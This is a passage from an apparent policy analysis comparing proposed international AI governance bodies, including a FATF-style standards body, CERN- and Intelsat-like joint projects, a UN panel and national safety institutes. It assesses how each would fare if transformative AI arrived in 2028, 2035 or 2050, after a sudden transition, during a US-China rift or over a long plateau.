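His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which combats money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, so no parliament had to ratify it. FATF examines whether each country's laws and regulators do their job, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a grey list or a black list. Many banks then stop doing business in blacklisted countries, because a mistake could bring them billions in fines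 and cut them off from dollar payments. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

An AI version would also begin with a declaration by leaders or ministers. Members would agree on standards, such as a ban on releasing models that pose serious biological risks, compulsory outside safety tests, and strict supervision whenever AI develops its own successors. Each country would write these standards into its own law, and the new body would certify the countries that had done so. Members could refuse to buy AI products from uncertified countries, or to sell them chips, cloud computing and chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have the most leverage because they supply machines, materials and memory that are hard to replace. The body would check compliance using data from cloud providers and information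 that leading developers agreed to share.

Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed an earlier version that also drew on the shipping and aviation agencies. An article in Fortune (2026) also argues for finance over nuclear arms control as a model, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure already spread around the world. Trade conditions have some political support too. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that President Macron of France wants companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can enter a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the call.

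Doing without inspectors avoids one large obstacle. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Trager points out that anyone can read American law to check whether it requires companies to report AI incidents. But a law on paper may have little effect. FATF recognised this problem in 2013, when it began grading how well countries' rules work separately from whether the rules exist. Cloud providers' data would also not reveal a model that a company trained secretly in its own data centre.

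Governments could found such a body within months, but its sanctions would probably take much longer. FATF, founded in 1989, published its first recommendations in 1990 and its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000. At that pace, an AI body founded in 2027 would have standards in 2028 and a list in 2038. On Kokotajlo's timeline, the standards have at least a 72% chance of coming before transformative AI, and the list has less than a 24% chance. On Ord's, the chances are about 90% for the standards and 50% for the list.

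An AI body could move faster by copying FATF's methods, and FATF itself can act quickly. Trager notes that it adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. But it already had 12 years of experience, and member countries still had to change their laws.

### A joint project to develop AI

Governments could also develop advanced AI together. Supporters usually cite either CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the consortium that ran the first commercial satellite network. The two models would lead to quite different projects.

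Twelve countries signed the convention to create CERN in 1953, and its first accelerator began work in 1957. An AI laboratory that followed the same schedule from 2027 would open in 2031 and then have to catch up with companies that already had the chips and the staff. CERN spends somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs a year, whereas each AI training run that RAND's researchers want to monitor costs $10 billion or more.

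Intelsat's members launched their first satellite in April 1965, less than eight months after signing the founding agreements. They could move this quickly because Comsat, an American company, had already ordered the satellite. The arrangement gave the United States control, since Comsat initially held about 61% of the consortium. The founding agreements were temporary, and the permanent ones that replaced them in 1973 reduced American power. The equivalent for AI would be for the United States to open its leading project to other countries on its own terms and promise to renegotiate later. That could work even if transformative AI arrives early, but it is hard to see why Washington would agree while it believes it can win alone.

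Neither project would stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) consider a stronger version, an "International Monopoly", which they think would need less invasive monitoring than some alternatives but might erode national sovereignty. Monitoring could be simpler because any large training run outside the monopoly would break the rules, so inspectors wouldn't have to judge whether each run was safe. But everyone outside the project would face much the same limits as under MIRI's proposed ban. American officials suggested international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused.

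Emery-Xu and his co-authors conclude that it is too soon to say whether a monopoly, a non-proliferation regime or a verification regime is most feasible for AI. A joint project, unlike a standards body, also risks bringing transformative AI forward by adding money and talent.

### The three dates compared

The table assumes that governments start the proposed bodies in 2027, that AI improves gradually, that the United States and China keep talking, and that funding continues. The entries are judgements based on the mandates and histories above.

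| Body | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2035 | Arrival in 2050 | Assumption likely to fail first | Cost if arrival comes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | Assessment of public evidence | Assessment, with more trust and experience | Assessment | Companies publish the evidence in time | Very low |
| Council of Europe convention | Little or nothing | Standards, mainly for public authorities | Standards, with years of practice behind them | Enough countries ratify | Low |
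| Institute network | Assessment and shared test methods | Assessment, test standards and perhaps some verification | The same, if governments keep funding it | Companies keep giving access | Low to moderate |
| Trager's standards body | Written standards, with few national laws behind them | Standards and reviews of national laws | Standards, trade conditions and partial verification | The United States and China both join | Moderate |
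| Joint project like CERN | Nothing | Assessment, from its own research | Assessment and perhaps standards | The project keeps up with private companies | High |
| Joint project like Intelsat | Assessment and emergency decisions, within the project only | The same, with wider membership | The same, plus standards for its members | The United States agrees to share control | High |

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the institutes are probably the most useful of these bodies, because they already employ people who can test frontier models. They could warn governments about a dangerous system that a company showed them, but could not make the company stop. A Chinese official would also have little reason to trust a warning from a network without Chinese members.

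The Council of Europe's convention needs at least four more ratifications, and takes effect about three months after the last of them. Its conference of parties might hold its first meeting just as transformative AI arrives. The convention looks better if arrival is late and gradual. By 2050, AI may have spread through courts, police forces and welfare offices, and a right to challenge its decisions might then protect more people than a limit on training. The convention's exemption for national security would still be a serious gap.

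If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the institutes would have time to become much more powerful. They could supply trained staff for an inspectorate if governments gave them a legal right to test models and they had spent years agreeing on methods. This would have a modest cost even if arrival slipped to 2050, because the staff would be testing ordinary AI systems in the meantime. Trager's body would impose larger costs during a long wait, since companies would comply with its standards for years and countries without a certificate might lose trade. A joint project would be by far the most expensive, though CERN has remained valuable for seven decades because physicists always had experiments to run there.

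### A sudden transition

Suppose the arrival date stays the same but AI goes from human level to far above it within weeks. The UN panel took ten weeks to report on an attack that was already over, so it would contribute almost nothing. The institutes might test a model before release, but a company would probably use such a system internally first. Trager's proposed body could adopt a new rule in an emergency, but national parliaments would have to turn it into law.

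A project like Intelsat would do best, provided it had built the system itself. Its members would already have access and a procedure for making decisions. If a private company or another country built the system first, those advantages would disappear.

The later a sudden transition comes, the more time governments have to prepare standing rules that work without a meeting, such as a legal duty to stop and report when a model begins to improve itself. The existing bodies have no authority to impose such a duty. Trager's proposal includes supervising self-improvement and being able to stop it, which makes it more useful against a sudden transition than its slow sanctions alone would. The leading countries would still have to put that rule into law beforehand.

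### A rift between the United States and China

If progress is gradual but the United States and China stop cooperating, for instance because of a conflict over Taiwan, the UN panel would probably survive. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and the General Assembly decides by vote, so neither government could end the panel alone. The panel would be less useful if either government stopped sharing information. The institute network never included China, so it would continue almost unchanged, but it would do nothing to reassure the Chinese government.

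Trager expects both the United States and China to join a standards body, especially if their trading partners do. In a rift between the two, it would more likely become the standards body of one bloc. His export conditions would put pressure on China, but they would be a weak threat against the United States, because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American protection. Lists such as FATF's work much better against small financial centres than against great powers. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist Russia over the next two years, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

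China might then promote rival standards. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-backed academy is leading an effort at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, to turn a standard for testing AI models into a working system. Western executives follow the ITU much less closely. Two sets of tests would be manageable because engineers could still compare them, but each bloc could certify its own companies and dismiss the other's warnings.

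The joint project changes most. If the United States and its allies ran it without China, the Chinese government would probably see it as a larger competitor. The project might improve safety among its members, but it would give China a reason to speed up its own AI development. A rift in 2028 would leave the American project years ahead of any joint alternative, while a rift in 2050 could split a project that both countries had come to rely on.

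### A long plateau

In a plateau, AI stops improving much for a decade or more, and governments lose interest. Their attention to AI has risen very quickly and could fall just as quickly. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, says in Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from close to 50 a year earlier and three in 2017.

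The UN panel looks vulnerable because its members' terms end in early 2029 and its listed donors are three governments and a foundation. On Ord's timeline, there is about a 90% chance that transformative AI arrives after those terms end. The General Assembly may decide in 2027 or 2028 whether to renew the panel, and that decision is therefore probably more important than anything in the panel's next report.

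National institutes are somewhat safer, because governments can give them other work. In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States renamed its own to emphasise standards and innovation. Such changes may keep the institutes funded, but one that spends 15 years testing ordinary software could lose the skills it needs to test dangerous AI.

FATF survived 30 years of temporary mandates before its members made it permanent in 2019. They needed it every year because money laundering never stopped. An AI standards body would probably last through a plateau if it also dealt with routine problems such as fraud, outages and faulty products. A body that existed only to prevent an AI takeover would have trouble justifying its budget after a decade of slow progress. The convention would survive most easily, because a treaty in force costs little to keep,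 but its text would become outdated because a single member can block an amendment.

A plateau would hurt the joint project most. Its members would have paid for new chips every few years as the old ones became obsolete, without getting a breakthrough. Intelsat avoided this problem by selling a service that customers wanted, and governments privatised it in 2001.

### Useful functions and missing ones

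Shared assessment is useful at all three dates and under all three changes of condition, though it helps little once a sudden transition has begun. It is cheap, it needs no agreement on the arrival date, and it can continue during a rift. The most valuable addition would be a common system for reporting incidents. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Stokel-Walker that the UN should concentrate on problems like this, which countries can't handle separately.

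Standards are useful in most cases if governments have time to put them into law and agree on at least the basic tests. Standards for test methods are the safer choice because an institute can use them immediately. Certification with trade conditions is valuable mainly if transformative AI arrives later and the great powers have working relations. A joint project helps in even fewer cases, where its members have the leading system or have persuaded everyone else not to build one.

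No international body now verifies what happens inside frontier AI projects. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). Opponents of a slowdown argue that the United States couldn't tell whether China was slowing down too. Verification would be useful in every scenario except perhaps a long plateau, but a rift makes it harder to create than any other function. Research on verification methods, at least, can proceed before relations improve.

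No AI body can make emergency decisions either. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is for passing on information. The UN Security Council can bind all member states quickly, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. It might act if both governments were equally frightened of a system that neither controlled, but it could not act against a dangerous project that belonged to one of them.

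The most recent attempt to fill these gaps came on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The organisers had not planned to negotiate rules at the summit, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. A statement of principles by late 2027 is realistic, but independent oversight by then is unrealistic if governments must first agree on who may inspect what. The deputy head of the ITU said in July that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

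### States without frontier developers

Most countries have no company that builds frontier AI, but their interests differ. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which supply chipmaking machines and chips, could still influence the terms of an agreement. They have more leverage in 2028 than they may in 2050, when China or others could have replaced their products, so they have reason to ask soon for a role in verification.

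Countries with neither developers nor essential suppliers have much less influence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Even many advanced economies lack the experts to assess frontier models. The Dialogue gives all these countries a seat, but it makes no decisions. A joint project like Intelsat could decide a great deal, but poor countries would have almost no votes if votes depended on investment, as they did in Intelsat's early years.

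Their immediate concerns also differ from those of Washington and Beijing. The panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that existing safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse. In East Africa, for example, an AI scam might use mobile money and a local language in which the developer never tested its model. Gill similarly says that risks do not arise only at the frontier.

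Trager's certificates could make matters worse for such countries. A government that can't afford a competent AI regulator might fail its review and lose access to chips or the best models, even though nobody is building dangerous AI there. Countries on FATF's grey list already face higher costs and lower investment. The scheme could require full certification only of countries that host large computing clusters, and let the others qualify with basic rules on security and resale. Members could also pay for poorer countries' regulators, which would give those countries a reason to join.

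Some help has begun through a UN-supported network for building AI expertise, in which WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) counts 27 centres. Guterres has also proposed a global fund. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises a brief that the UN panel published in November. The panel's brief finds that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, and that they can use tests written with native speakers to judge how well a system works in their own languages.

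This kind of expertise would do little to control transformative AI in 2028, but it would help a country notice local harm, decide which foreign systems to allow, and avoid relying entirely on a developer's assurances. By 2035 or 2050, the same people could take part in international testing as equals. If transformative AI never arrived, a hospital in Eritrea would still need to know that its translation software might turn "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", an error the UN panel cites from tests in Tigrinya.
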